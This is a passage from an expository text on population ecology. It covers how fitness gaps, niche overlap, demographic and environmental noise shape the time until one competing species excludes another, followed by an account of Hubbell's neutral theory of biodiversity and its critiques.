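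Halving the fitness gap always doubles the exclusion time if chance plays no part, but with chance included, each halving lengthens the time by a smaller proportion than the one before. In a population of 1,000 that starts with equal shares, narrowing the gap from 10 to 5 percent raises the expected time from 52 to 91 generations, an increase of three quarters. Narrowing it from 1 to 0.5 percent raises the time from 317 to 495 generations, and narrowing it from 0.1 to 0.05 percent raises it from 681 to 690. Closing the gap completely adds only three more generations. The previous section's formula, which leaves out chance, gives about 6,900 generations for a gap of 0.1 percent.

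When two species start with equal shares, the exclusion time is the same whichever one has the advantage. Its graph against the fitness gap is therefore symmetrical around zero and flat at the top, so removing a very small gap barely delays exclusion. The maximum time, N ln 2, depends only on the population size, N.

In the previous section, a larger population delayed exclusion much less than a narrower gap did. That remains true when cN is large, but the reverse is true when cN is small. For example, with 1,000 individuals and a gap of 0.1 percent, halving the gap delays exclusion by 9 generations, while doubling the population delays it by about 610.

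Closing a small gap delays exclusion more in larger populations. With a gap of 0.1 percent, the expected exclusion time is about 3,170 generations for 10,000 individuals and 5,210 for 100,000. Closing the gap completely would raise the expected time for 100,000 individuals to about 69,000 generations, 13 times as long. For 1,000 individuals, the same change would add less than 2 percent.

Narrowing the gap also raises the weaker species' probability of outlasting its rival, which was zero in the calculations without chance. Going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises this probability from 0.7 to 38 percent, arguably a greater benefit than the extra time. This benefit is also limited, because even with no gap the probability cannot exceed the species' starting share. Two equal species that start with equal shares are equally likely to be the one that disappears.

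Making two competitors more equal does not always prolong their coexistence. If one species starts with 90 percent of 1,000 individuals, the two coexist for about 325 generations on average when they are equal, but about 350 when the more common species has a 0.1 percent disadvantage. This disadvantage tends to bring its share down towards half, where neither species is likely to disappear soon. Once the weaker species is the rarer one, the same disadvantage hastens its loss.

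All these times depend on the gap staying constant. Cremer and colleagues point out that in real ecosystems the rules of competition change, sometimes before either type would have gone extinct.

### Equal averages with unequal luck

In the Moran model, equal competitors have the same average number of offspring and are equally exposed to chance. Real species with the same average may differ in how much chance affects them. Two plant species can produce the same average number of seeds per seedling even if nearly all seedlings of the first survive to produce a few seeds each, while most seedlings of the second die and a few produce a great many. The second species' numbers depend much more on luck.

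In *Asymmetric Variability*, Turkia and Shnerb (2024) analysed this case, building on a model that Jops and O'Dwyer proposed in 2023. Two species share a habitat with room for J juveniles. Each juvenile matures with probability p₁ or p₂, depending on its species, and then produces an average of m/p₁ or m/p₂ seeds. The species less likely to mature therefore produces more seeds per adult, and a juvenile of either species leaves m seeds on average. All adults then die, and seeds drawn at random fill the J places for the next generation.

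If species 1 starts with share x and seeds are plentiful, its chance of winning is

p₁x / (p₁x + p₂(1 − x))

When p₁ and p₂ are equal, this is x, as in the Moran model. Otherwise the steadier species has an advantage. The table shows the results when every juvenile of the steadier species matures and the two species start with equal shares.

| Juveniles of the more variable species that mature | Steadier species' chance of winning | Expected exclusion time in generations (J = 1,000) |
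|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 924 |
| 1 in 5 | 83% | 462 |

The more variable species thus faces a higher risk of loss, and the two species coexist for less time. The difference is larger for a single newcomer. A steady newcomer has about five times the usual one-in-J chance of taking over when only one in five residents matures. A variable newcomer among steady residents has only a fifth of the usual chance.

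The disadvantage arises because good and bad luck do not cancel out. A population that grows by half and then shrinks by half ends at three quarters of its original size. When the variable species has a lucky year, many of its extra seeds also compete with each other for the same J places. Its expected share therefore falls slightly each generation, as if it had a fitness gap of (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)/J, where species 2 is the variable one. If one in five of its juveniles matures, the gap is 0.4 percent a generation in a population of 1,000 and 0.0004 percent in a population of a million.

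The chances of winning in the table do not depend on population size, because drift and this hidden disadvantage weaken at the same rate as populations grow. But they apply only when average fitness is exactly equal. Turkia and Shnerb find that when the steadier species also has a substantial disadvantage s in average fitness, it can overcome this only if the variable species' chance of maturing is below about 1/(Js). They simulated 100 juveniles with a 10 percent fitness gap, so the threshold was one in ten. When nine in ten of the variable species' juveniles matured, the steadier species almost always lost unless it started with nearly the whole habitat. When only one in a hundred matured, the steadier species had the advantage despite producing fewer seeds. In a population of 100,000 with the same gap, the variable species' chance of maturing would have to be below one in 10,000.

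A larger population does not average out good and bad years that affect a whole species at once. In another simulation with 100 juveniles, a species whose juveniles all matured competed against one with a maturation rate of one in ten. Only the first species had yearly swings in seed output. It had the advantage when the swings were about 3 percent, but lost it when they were about 58 percent. Turkia and Shnerb conclude that unequal demographic noise matters mainly in small communities, and they expect fitness gaps or environmental swings to decide the outcome in large ones.

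## Why stabilization changes the outcome and not only the delay

Two equal competitors with complete overlap drift until one disappears, because nothing corrects a chance loss. Incomplete overlap provides a correction. Suppose each of two equal species would number K individuals on its own in the Lotka–Volterra model, and let a be the harm an individual does to the other species divided by the harm it does to its own. For equal species, a is the same as Chesson's niche overlap, ρ. If overlap is high and species 1 has a share x of a full habitat, its per-head growth exceeds its competitor's by about

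r(1 − a)(1 − 2x)

With r = 1 per generation and an overlap of 0.9, a species with 40 percent of the individuals grows 2 percent per generation faster than its competitor, and a species close to extinction grows 10 percent faster. A species with more than half of the individuals grows more slowly than its competitor. This difference moves the shares back toward an even split from either side, whereas a fitness gap favors the same species whatever its share.

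### Three ways exclusion time grows with population size

Danino, Kessler and Shnerb (2016) point out in *Stability of two-species communities* that chance always eventually removes one of the competitors in a finite population, so the puzzle of diversity is about timescales. The clearest way to compare timescales is to see how exclusion time changes with population size.

When competitors' niches overlap completely, the time to exclusion grows with the logarithm of population size if one has a fixed disadvantage, and in proportion to population size if they are equal. Under stable coexistence, it grows exponentially with population size. Random fluctuations must then reduce a species from its usual abundance to zero, even though it tends to recover whenever it falls below that abundance. In a larger population, this decline takes more unlikely steps, and because their probabilities multiply,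 extinction becomes much less likely.

| Individuals | 1 percent fitness gap, complete overlap | Equal, complete overlap | Equal, overlap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 generations | 69 generations | about 200 generations |
| 1,000 | 317 | 693 | hundreds of billions |
| 10,000 | 517 | 6,931 | more than 10¹⁰⁰ |

With only 100 individuals, coexistence times in the three cases differ by a factor of about three. With 10,000, the stabilized pair will coexist for longer than any habitat lasts, while the pair with a fitness gap coexists for 517 generations.

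Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, call coexistence stable if the extinction time grows faster than in proportion to population size, and unstable if it grows more slowly. They simulated three species on a grid, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third. When individuals moved little, the chance that two species had died out after as many generations as the grid had sites fell towards zero as the grid grew. When individuals moved a lot, that chance rose towards one. The competitive relationships were the same in both cases, so knowing which species beats which would not have been enough to tell the two outcomes apart.

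### The transition at complete overlap

Badali and Zilman calculated how exclusion time changes as overlap increases from none to complete. In their stochastic version of the Lotka–Volterra model, every individual reproduces at rate r, and crowding affects only the death rate. An individual of species 1 dies at rate r(x₁ + ax₂)/K, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of individuals in each species. For species 2, x₁ and x₂ are swapped.

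Badali and Zilman calculated the expected exclusion time by listing every possible pair of population sizes up to a cutoff of 5K and putting the rates of moving between neighbouring pairs into a matrix. Inverting the matrix gives the average time the system spends in each state before one species disappears, and the sum of these times is the expected exclusion time. The cutoff had almost no effect on the result. They used this method because simulation is impractical when exclusion takes exponentially long, and standard approximations capture the general trend but do not get both the exponential part and the factor in front of it right.

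They then fitted the results, starting from the stable mixture, with the formula

exclusion time = e^h K^g e^(fK)

where h, g and f depend only on the overlap. With no overlap, f is 1 and g is −1, which matches the known time of about e^K/(2K) for the first of two independent populations to die out. With complete overlap, f is 0 and g is 1, so the time is proportional to K, as in the Moran model. Between these extremes, f falls smoothly and reaches zero only when overlap is complete.

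Badali and Zilman conclude that two species will effectively coexist unless they have exactly the same niche. This is right in the limit of very large populations, where any positive f dominates the formula. But f can be so small that it dominates only in populations larger than a habitat can hold.

### How much stabilization is enough

A simpler approximation shows how the required population depends on overlap. Badali and Zilman compare the stable mixture to a ball at the bottom of a bowl. Chance keeps jolting the ball, and a species disappears when the ball escapes. The escape time grows roughly as e raised to the height of the barrier, which they estimate as

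barrier = K(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

At K = 1,000 and an overlap of 0.9, each species usually has about 526 individuals, with a standard deviation of about 73, so extinction is more than seven standard deviations away. The barrier is half the square of that distance, or about 26. At an overlap of 0.99, each species still has about 503 individuals, but the pull is so weak that the standard deviation is about 224. Extinction is little more than two standard deviations away, and the barrier is only 2.5.

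The height of the barrier does not give the exclusion time by itself, because the factor in front of the exponential also matters. When overlap is high, the total population stays close to K, and the previous section's equation for exclusion time gains just one term:

T″ + K(1 − a)(1 − 2x)T′ = −K/(x(1 − x))

The product K(1 − a) measures stabilization relative to drift, much as cN measured a fitness gap relative to drift. Solving the equation for K = 1,000 and equal starting shares gives these approximate times to exclusion.

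| Overlap | Barrier | Expected exclusion time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 693 |
| 0.999 | 0.25 | 750 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 1,800 |
| 0.95 | 13 | a few million |
| 0.9 | 26 | hundreds of billions |

A 1 percent difference in needs therefore gives two species little protection from drift in a community of 1,000 individuals. A pair with an overlap of 0.99 would need about 10,500 individuals to have the same barrier as a pair with an overlap of 0.9 has at 1,000. In theory both pairs coexist stably, and each species grows when rare, but at 1,000 individuals only the pair with an overlap of 0.9 is safe from drift.

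Badali and Zilman are more optimistic, writing that a K of 40 is enough for effective coexistence of any two species whose niches are not identical. However, they require only that the pair outlast equal competitors with complete overlap. By the equation above, a pair with an overlap of 0.99 and a K of 40 lasts roughly 29 generations, about 3 percent longer than those competitors. In even smaller populations, they found that some stabilized pairs lose a species sooner than the Moran model predicts.

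Stabilization also makes a new species more likely to establish itself. In a large habitat, the probability that a single newcomer's descendants grow to half of the total population is about 1 − a, where a is the overlap. At an overlap of 0.9, that is 10 percent whether the habitat holds a thousand individuals or a million. With complete overlap, the probability is 2/K in a habitat of K individuals, or 0.2 percent for a thousand. Most newcomers still fail at an overlap of 0.9, although their expected growth is positive, because chance usually removes them in the first few generations.

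Some evidence suggests that real species can have enough stabilization to coexist for a long time even in small populations. Schreiber and co-authors predicted that stable pairs of annual plants would last 1,000 years or more in communities of ten. That is close to the maximum in Badali and Zilman's model, where two species with no overlap and a K of 10 last about 1,100 generations. The two models differ, but the comparison suggests that these plants limit themselves far more than they limit each other. *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* (2024) notes an exception in the plant simulations, where coexistence became unreliable when a species started at extremely low abundance. In the beetle communities, demographic stochasticity caused almost all of the prediction uncertainty, and accuracy would rise to 99 percent without it. The study nevertheless concludes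 that models without chance can often account for long-term coexistence.

### When the fitness gap is too wide

All these pairs were equally fit. A fitness gap moves the stable mixture towards the stronger species, which leaves the weaker one closer to zero. If the gap is s per generation and overlap is high, the same reasoning gives a barrier to the weaker species' loss of roughly

K(1 − a)/4 × (1 − s/(1 − a))²

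With K = 1,000 and an overlap of 0.9, the barrier falls from 25 with no gap to about 6 with a gap of 5 percent and zero with a gap of 10 percent. With a 10 percent gap, the weaker species no longer grows when rare, and exclusion time again depends on the logarithm of population size.

Equalizing can thus greatly lengthen exclusion time once some stabilization is present. In this example, closing a 5 percent gap raises the exponential factor by more than a hundred million. With complete overlap, closing the same gap would raise the exclusion time only from 91 generations to 693.

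Badali and Zilman found the same weakening in their exact calculation. They fixed the effect of species 2 on species 1 at half the effect of species 1 on itself, and strengthened the effect of species 1 on species 2. The exponential term became much smaller than for equal species, and coexistence ended when species 1 harmed species 2 as much as species 2 harmed itself. At that point Chesson's overlap is only 0.71, but species 1 is 1.41 times as fit as species 2, the limit set by his inequality.

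The balance between advantage and stabilization also determines the fate of new mutants. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities*, modelled a mutant that competes with its parent strain among many other species. The two strains have almost the same needs. As the mutant spreads, the community's response reduces its advantage, which becomes

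s_inv − ηf

where s_inv is the mutant's advantage when rare, f is its share of the two strains' combined population, and η is the strength of the feedback. Remarkably, this one extra number, η, summarizes the effect of the entire community. It is larger when the mutant differs more from its parent and when the community has more unoccupied niches.

If s_inv is negative, the mutant dies out. If s_inv exceeds η, the mutant keeps its advantage at every share and, once established, usually replaces its parent. Between these values, selection pulls the mutant towards a share of s_inv/η. The time until one strain disappears then grows exponentially with the effective population size, which determines the strength of drift. For a given population size, this time is longest when s_inv is about half of η. Without the feedback, the longest time grows only in proportion to population size.

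When s_inv is less than half of η, the mutant settles into coexistence with its parent at a share below one half, where chance is more likely to eliminate the mutant than the parent. A moderately beneficial mutant is therefore much less likely to replace its parent than it would be if its advantage were constant.

Li and colleagues also used bacterial strains of 17 species, from 19 samples taken over five months from a patient's gut, to estimate the feedback. The feedback was positive during an illness and during recovery after antibiotics, but the data from before the illness were too weak for a confident estimate. The product of η and the effective population size was about 16 to 25, which implies a barrier of at most 4 to 6. Two evenly matched strains would then coexist for roughly 5 to 25 times as long as under drift alone. This is a considerable extension, but far short of the billions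 of generations in the earlier example, and the estimate comes from only one patient.

### Runs of bad years

The exponential law assumes that chance affects each individual separately, but a drought or a cold winter can reduce a whole species at once.

Yahalom, Steinmetz and Shnerb (2019), in *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment*, worked out what this does to a population that limits its own growth. Its average growth rate when rare is r₀, and the environment raises or lowers this rate by σ in spells that last τ generations on average. They found three regimes:

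- If r₀ is negative, extinction time grows with the logarithm of the starting population.
- If r₀ is greater than σ, the population can grow from low numbers even in bad spells, and extinction time grows exponentially with the size the habitat supports.
- If r₀ is positive but less than σ, extinction time grows as N^q, a power of population size.

The power law is easiest to derive when r₀ is only a little below σ. In a bad spell, a small population shrinks at the rate σ − r₀, so falling from N individuals to one takes about ln(N)/(σ − r₀) generations. The probability that a bad spell lasts that long is e^(−ln(N)/(τ(σ − r₀))), which equals N^(−1/(τ(σ − r₀))), so the expected wait for such a spell is proportional to N^(1/(τ(σ − r₀))). When r₀ is much smaller than σ, the population instead declines through a mixture of good and bad spells, and the exponent q is about 2r₀/(σ²τ).

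Suppose a species grows by 10 percent per generation when rare, as in the earlier pair with an overlap of 0.9, and the environment shifts this rate by 50 percentage points in spells of two generations. Then q is 0.4, and a population a thousand times larger lasts only about 16 times as long. This coexistence is unstable by Reichenbach and colleagues' criterion, even though the species grows when rare. Stabilization still helps, because without it exclusion time in a fluctuating environment grows only with the square of ln N.

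When r₀ is close to σ, the population fluctuates around its usual size until a rare run of bad spells quickly drives it extinct. When r₀ is small, the decline to extinction can take up much of the population's lifetime. Yahalom and colleagues argue that conservationists can hope to identify and remove the causes of a slow decline, but that predicting a rare run of bad spells from a short record is usually hopeless.

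Environmental fluctuations can also stabilize coexistence. Danino and colleagues give the example of a forest with eight red trees and two green ones. One tree dies at random, and the species favoured by the weather, which is equally likely to be red or green, replaces it. Green has a 40 percent chance of gaining a tree (0.8 × 0.5) and a 10 percent chance of losing one (0.2 × 0.5). The rare species therefore gains more in its good years, on average, than it loses in its bad ones, which ecologists call the storage effect.

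In the full model of Danino and colleagues, fluctuations of size γ raise a rare species' average growth by about γ²/2 per generation. A fixed disadvantage larger than this cancels the stabilization, so with fluctuations of 20 percent, the limit is a disadvantage of 2 percent. If the environment typically changes after a tenth of a generation, exclusion time in very large communities grows as the tenth power of population size with no fixed disadvantage and as the fifth power with a disadvantage of 1 percent, but the power law disappears at 2 percent.

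In this model, stronger fluctuations raise a species' growth rate when rare, but they also make abundances more variable, so the exponent doesn't change when average fitnesses are equal. In *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence* (2020), Pande and colleagues argued that ecologists should therefore trust the sign of this rate but not its size, and gave examples in which a higher rate went with a shorter time to extinction. *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* (2020) compares the rate with a ratio that also accounts for the strength of the fluctuations. Johnson and Hastings agree that the sign matters more, but maintain that the size is still informative, for example about whether a particular group of newcomers will establish itself. The barrier calculations support a middle position, since a larger growth rate when rare prolongs coexistence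 if the population size and the fluctuations stay the same.

Field data suggest that the power law may be common. Yahalom and colleagues reanalysed two surveys that related the initial size of populations to their survival, one of plants over 10 years and one of birds over 80. Both fitted a power law with q between 0.3 and 0.5. An exponential law fitted only if a population of 100 lasted less than three times as long as a single individual, which they considered unlikely. In fragments of Amazonian forest, slowing the loss of bird species tenfold required a thousand times the area, which suggests a q of about one third. The true value may be higher, because large fragments may start with more species that are scarce. The surveys were noisy. Together, these studies show how slowly persistence can rise with population size in nature, but none isolated pairs of competitors, so they don't show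 how much of the extinction risk comes from competition.

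## Hubbell's neutral theory: how diversity lasts while species do not

Hubbell's neutral theory explains diversity without stabilization, which keeps particular species in a community. Drift removes equal species one after another, but new ones keep arriving.

### From islands to forests

In the 1960s Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson tried to explain why islands have fewer species than equally large areas of mainland. They proposed that the number of species on an island settles where new arrivals balance local extinctions, so the number stays roughly constant even though the species keep changing. Island populations are small, so they die out more often, and replacements have further to travel. This theory of island biogeography treats all species as identical and predicts only how many there are.

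Geneticists developed a similar idea about gene variants. In 1968 Kimura proposed that drift alone could explain much of the variation in DNA and proteins. The ecologist Hal Caswell built a comparable model of ecological communities in the 1970s, but it did not match the patterns in real ecosystems (Azaele, Suweis and colleagues, 2015, *Statistical Mechanics of Ecological Systems*).

Hubbell tested his ideas on tropical trees on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where ecologists count every tree and shrub more than a centimetre thick in a 50-hectare plot. According to Matthews and Whittaker (2014), in *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution*, Hubbell found that some species differed clearly, but 75 percent shared much the same shade-tolerant way of life. He thought niche theory could not explain why there were so many of these shade-tolerant species.

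In *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography*, Hubbell (2001) made two main changes to the theory of island biogeography. He added the origin of new species, and he treated individuals, rather than species, as equal. A common species is then less likely to die out than a rare one because it has more members. MacArthur and Wilson had to supply the extinction rate, but Hubbell's model predicts it from population sizes.

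Hubbell called a theory neutral if every individual follows the same rules, whatever its species. This definition includes models in which all species gain the same advantage when rare, even though such an advantage is stabilizing. Azaele and colleagues call these models symmetric and use the word neutral only for models without the advantage. The model in Hubbell's book has no such advantage, so it is neutral in both senses.

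### One death in a local community

The model has two levels. The local community, such as a forest plot, holds J individuals. The metacommunity is the much larger region around it, with J_M individuals.

Hubbell assumed that the habitat is always full at both levels, so a newcomer can establish only when another individual dies. He called this rule zero-sum because one species can gain a member only if another loses one. Matthews and Whittaker report that relaxing the rule does not change the form of the predicted abundances.

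Suppose a plot holds 100 trees, 20 of them figs, while figs make up 5 percent of the trees in the region. One step of the local process goes as follows:

1. One tree, picked at random, dies. There is a 20 percent chance that it is a fig.
2. With probability m, an immigrant from the metacommunity takes its place. Otherwise, the offspring of another tree in the plot does.

If m is 0.1, each death has a 14.9 percent chance of adding a fig tree and a 16.4 percent chance of removing one. Otherwise the number of figs stays the same. The average change per death is m(p − x), where p is the figs' share of the region and x their share of the plot, which here is a loss of 0.015 trees. Immigration thus pulls the plot towards the composition of the region.

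This pull from immigration can look like stabilization. If an ecologist cut down all but one of the figs, their number would at first rise by about 0.4 trees per generation, even though figs have no advantage when rare. Hubbell pointed out that a neutral community can recover its old composition after a local disturbance, so such a recovery is not evidence against drift. To test whether a species grows when rare, ecologists therefore need to keep out immigrants or subtract them.

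### One death in the metacommunity

The metacommunity receives no immigrants. When an individual dies, the offspring of another usually takes its place, but with a small probability, ν, the replacement is the first member of a new species.

Every existing species therefore declines slightly, on average. It can gain a member only through reproduction, but it can lose one either to another species' offspring or to a new species. The expected loss is a fraction ν of its members per generation. In a region of a billion trees where a new species replaces one dead tree in 20 million, this loss is far too small to measure, and chance affects a species' numbers much more. But unlike the figs in the plot, a species that declines across the whole region has nothing to restore its numbers.

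Hubbell's biodiversity number, θ, combines the size of the region with the rate at which new species form. With one death at a time,

θ = ν(J_M − 1)/(1 − ν)

which is very close to J_Mν, the average number of new species per generation. The billion trees in the example have a θ of 50. Kopp, in *Speciation and the neutral theory of biodiversity*, gives the number as 2J_Mν and notes that the exact formula depends on the details of the model. The factor of two applies when whole generations replace each other at once.

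### How many species are common and how many are rare

θ determines how the individuals in the metacommunity divide into species. Suppose an ecologist samples trees one at a time. After i trees, the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet in the sample is θ/(θ + i). With θ = 2, the second tree is a new species with probability 2/3, the third with probability 2/4 and the fourth with probability 2/5. All four trees therefore belong to different species with probability 2/3 × 2/4 × 2/5, or 13 percent.

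The same reasoning gives the probability of every possible sample. Warren Ewens published the general formula in 1972, for variants of a gene. If φ₁ species have one individual each, φ₂ species have two, and so on, the probability of a sample of J individuals is

J! / [θ(θ + 1)…(θ + J − 1)] × the product, over every abundance n, of (θ/n)^φₙ / φₙ!

| Four trees, θ = 2 | Probability |
|---|---|
| All of one species | 10% |
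| Three of one species and one of another | 27% |
| Two of each of two species | 10% |
| Two of one species and one each of two others | 40% |
| All of different species | 13% |

Averaging over all possible samples gives the expected number of species with exactly n individuals:

(θ/n) × [J(J − 1)…(J − n + 1)] / [(J + θ − 1)(J + θ − 2)…(J + θ − n)]

For the four trees this comes to 1.6 species with one tree, 0.6 with two, 0.27 with three and 0.1 with four, which makes about 2.6 species in all. In a large community the formula approaches

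θxⁿ/n, where x = J/(J + θ)

This is the log-series, which the statistician R. A. Fisher and two colleagues proposed in 1943 to describe samples of animals. Hubbell's model derives the curve from births, deaths and new species, a mechanism that Fisher's version lacked.

In a log-series, more species have one individual than any other number. A sample of 1,000 trees from a region with θ = 5 should contain about 27 species, of which five have one tree, two or three have two, and one or two have three. Just over half of the species have ten trees or fewer, and together they hold only 5 percent of the trees. All this inequality comes from chance, so being common alone does not show that a species is a better competitor.

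### What immigration contributes

A local community with little immigration has fewer rare species than the log-series predicts, because drift removes them quickly and they return slowly. Its abundances look more like a lognormal distribution, in which most species are moderately common and few are very rare. *Analytic solution of Hubbell's model of local community dynamics* describes how the distribution changes from a log-series to something more like a lognormal as immigration falls.

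In *Neutral Theory and Relative Species Abundance in Ecology*, Volkov, Banavar and colleagues derived a formula for the local abundances and fitted it to data on 21,457 trees of 225 species from the Barro Colorado plot. The best fit had m = 0.1 and θ of about 47.

The trees' ancestry explains the figure of 225 species. Traced back far enough, every tree in the plot descends from an immigrant, and many trees share the same one. The number of distinct immigrant ancestors, A, is about I ln(1 + J/I), where I = m(J − 1)/(1 − m). With the fitted values, A is roughly 5,500. These immigrants are a random sample of the region's trees, so they include about θ ln(1 + A/θ) species, or 225.

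The table shows what would happen to the plot with other rates of immigration and the same θ.

| Immigration probability m | Immigrant ancestors of the trees | Expected species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,457 | 289 |
| 0.1 | 5,490 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 146 |
| 0.001 | 150 | 67 |
| 0 | none | 1 |

The plot's diversity falls slowly at first, and the plot keeps dozens of species even when immigrants replace only one in a thousand dead trees. Without immigration, the local process is the Moran model with many species instead of two. Drift then removes all but one of the 225 species, which takes about 21,000 tree generations on average.

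The region depends on new species in the same way. Adler and colleagues note that if ν were zero, drift would eventually leave the metacommunity with one species. Immigrants could then no longer bring new species to the plot.

### Steady diversity and passing species

Hubbell wrote that the theory of island biogeography predicts "only a diversity equilibrium, not a taxonomic equilibrium." The same is true of his own theory. The region of a billion trees with θ = 50 has about 840 species on average. In every generation, about 50 new species appear and 50 disappear, so the average species lasts only 17 generations. Half of the new species die out before their first member leaves any offspring.

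A few species become common and last much longer. The last of the 840 original species disappears after about 90 million generations on average. By then the region still has about 840 species, but none of them are originals. The model therefore predicts that the forest will stay diverse even though its original species, including figs, will all disappear.

Hubbell accepted that all species are transient, but he estimated that most species that reach even modest worldwide abundance last for millions to tens of millions of years. He argued that this is long enough for most purposes.

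The model's turnover rates are less believable than its steady diversity. Kopp reports that the best-fitting version for a 50-hectare plot of tropical forest implies 25 new species every century and a mean species lifetime of about 1,100 years. A successful species would take as long as flowering plants have existed to reach 1 percent of the individuals. Both problems arise because each new species starts as a single individual. Nearly all new species go extinct right away, and drift takes an extremely long time to make the rest common.

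One repair, proposed in *Protracted speciation revitalizes the neutral theory of biodiversity* (Rosindell, Cornell and colleagues, 2010), is to count a new lineage as a species only after it has survived for some number of generations. Short-lived lineages then count as variation within the parent species. Kopp finds that this gives much more realistic species lifetimes and speciation rates while hardly changing the predicted abundances. Letting existing species split at random into two also makes lifetimes more realistic, but it usually fits the abundance data worse, sometimes much worse.

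### The case for the theory

Hubbell called complete neutrality "patently false" but wanted to see how much a theory could explain while assuming it. He argued that it explains a great deal with very little. Earlier theories of abundance took the number of species as given, while his predicts the number of species, how common each one is, and how the number rises with area. For a local community, the theory needs only θ, m and J, and a census supplies J.

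The assumption is also weaker than many critics suppose. Morrow points out in *Neutral and Niche Theory in Community Ecology* that the model requires equal chances of birth, death and dispersal, not identical niches. Two tree species can have different pollinators or growth strategies and still have the same chances. Such differences are compatible with the model as long as they don't create a fitness gap or make each species limit itself more than it limits the other.

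Neutral theory often fits abundance data well. Volkov and colleagues compared their neutral formula with a lognormal curve on data from Barro Colorado. Their formula had one adjustable parameter, because the census fixed the numbers of trees and species, while the lognormal had three. The neutral formula still fit slightly better, with a chi-square of 3.20 against 3.89 (lower is better). But the lognormal fit slightly better for a forest at Pasoh in Malaysia.

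Rosindell, Hubbell and Etienne (2011), in *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography at Age Ten*, also value the theory for its quantitative null models, which describe what a community would look like without adaptive differences, so that ecologists can judge how much those differences explain. Rosindell and colleagues thought that researchers had concentrated too much on abundance distributions and should apply the theory more widely. Azaele and colleagues compare neutral theory to the ideal gas model, which ignores the forces between molecules but is a useful starting point and is informative when it fails.

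Rosindell, Hubbell and colleagues (2012), in *The case for ecological neutral theory*, explain that ecologists cannot use the theory as a null hypothesis and as an approximation at the same time. Rejecting a null hypothesis gives evidence of other processes, whereas an approximation is false from the start and only has to be close enough for its purpose. Morrow doubts that neutral theory is a null model for niche theories, because it leaves out competitive differences but contains processes of its own, such as drift and migration. She argues that ecologists should instead test neutral theory against a suitable null model.

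### What a good fit can show

Niche models can produce the same abundance patterns as neutral models. Adler and colleagues write that all sides of the debate now agree on this, and Volkov and colleagues had already warned that fitting abundance patterns does not adequately test the underlying theory.

The clearest example uses a model in which every species does better when rare. In the version that Azaele and colleagues describe, this changes the expected number of species with n individuals from θxⁿ/n to

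θxⁿ/(n + c)

where c measures the strength of the advantage. A positive c reduces the number of very rare species, because rare species tend to grow out of the lowest abundance classes. Limited immigration also reduces their number, but by letting drift remove them. Azaele and colleagues show fits of both models to tree data from six tropical forests, including Barro Colorado and Pasoh. One model has stabilization and the other has none, so they make opposite predictions about what happens to a species that becomes rare, yet both can account for the same census.

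The log-series is also weak evidence of neutrality. Kopp notes that it appears in models with unequal species too, provided that each new species starts as a single individual. It seems to depend more on how a model introduces species than on whether they are equal.

The neutral model's flexibility also makes a good fit weaker evidence for it. *Invariance in ecological pattern* (2019) attributes the model's success to its ability to produce both log-series and lognormal-like shapes. *Reinterpreting Maximum Entropy in Ecology* (2017) points out that ecologists usually estimate the speciation parameter from the same abundances they want to explain. Matthews and Whittaker add that θ and m can serve purely to describe a curve's shape, and that their best-fitting values may be ecologically unrealistic. Independent measurements of immigration and speciation, or data on how populations change over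 time, would make the test much harder to pass.

None of this supports niche theory, which has the same difficulty. For example, similar species may live on different islands because competition separated them or because they arrived by different routes. Abundance data do not settle which theory is right, and the fits mainly show that models can produce realistic-looking communities without strong niche differences.

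### Is it a theory of coexistence?

In 1997, before Hubbell's book appeared, Peter Chesson and Nancy Huntly argued that niche differences are essential to coexistence at some scale of space or time. Hubbell replied that niche differences are not essential if coexistence means living in the same place for geologically significant periods.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Hubbell did not claim that equal species recover from rarity, and Chesson's theory allows species without stabilization to live side by side for a very long time. They differ over whether to call this coexistence. Johnson and Hastings list neutral theory among the proposed explanations for coexistence, but it fails the usual test, which is that a species must grow when rare. In the metacommunity, a rare species' growth rate is −ν, slightly below zero. By this standard, neutral theory explains how many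 species a region contains at any one time and how common they are, but not coexistence.

Hubbell wrote, "We no longer need better theories of species coexistence." He wanted theories of which species are present, how abundant they are and how long they persist, because ecologists can compare such theories with data. He also objected to requiring an acceptable theory to explain indefinite coexistence, since every species eventually goes extinct.

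Hubbell was right that a theory should predict how long species persist, but the fact that all species go extinct is not evidence for drift over stabilization, because changes in climate or new diseases can also destroy a stabilized species.

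## What small differences do to a neutral community

Hubbell never believed that species are exactly equal, so his theory can describe real forests only if its predictions still hold when species are somewhat unequal. In a local plot that receives many immigrants, the predictions hold even with considerable inequality, but in the metacommunity almost any inequality makes them fail.

### One slightly better species

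Take the region of a billion trees from the previous section, where a new species replaces one dead tree in 20 million and about 840 species live at any one time. Suppose one species reproduces slightly better than the others, by a fraction s, while the rest remain equal. When it holds a share x of the trees, its average growth per head in each generation is

s(1 − x) − ν

The advantage matters less as the species spreads, because more of its competitors belong to the same species. The species also loses a small number of sites to new species, at rate ν. Its growth stops when the gain from its advantage, s, balances this loss, at a share of 1 − ν/s. To hold nearly every site, the species only needs an advantage much larger than ν, which is 0.000005 percent here.

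The other species now decline at a rate of about s, not ν, so their expected number falls from θ ln(1/ν) to θ ln(1/s).

| Advantage of one species | Trees left for all other species | Number of species |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 840 |
| 0.01% | 500,000 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 345 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 230 |

The number of species understates the damage. When one species has an advantage of 0.1 percent, the region keeps about two fifths of its species, but the better one holds all but 50,000 of the billion trees. The takeover is also fast compared with drift alone, which would need about 90 million generations. The better species goes from 1 to 99 percent of the trees in about 9,200 generations, and the other original species are gone within a few tens of thousands.

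Competitive differences have less effect in a local plot, as long as the region around it stays the same, because immigration dilutes any advantage. If figs make up 5 percent of the region and immigrants fill one vacancy in ten, a 1 percent advantage within the plot raises the figs' share there only to about 5.5 percent, and a 10 percent advantage raises it to about 18 percent. Neutral theory can therefore fit a single plot well even when species differ enough to invalidate its account of the region.

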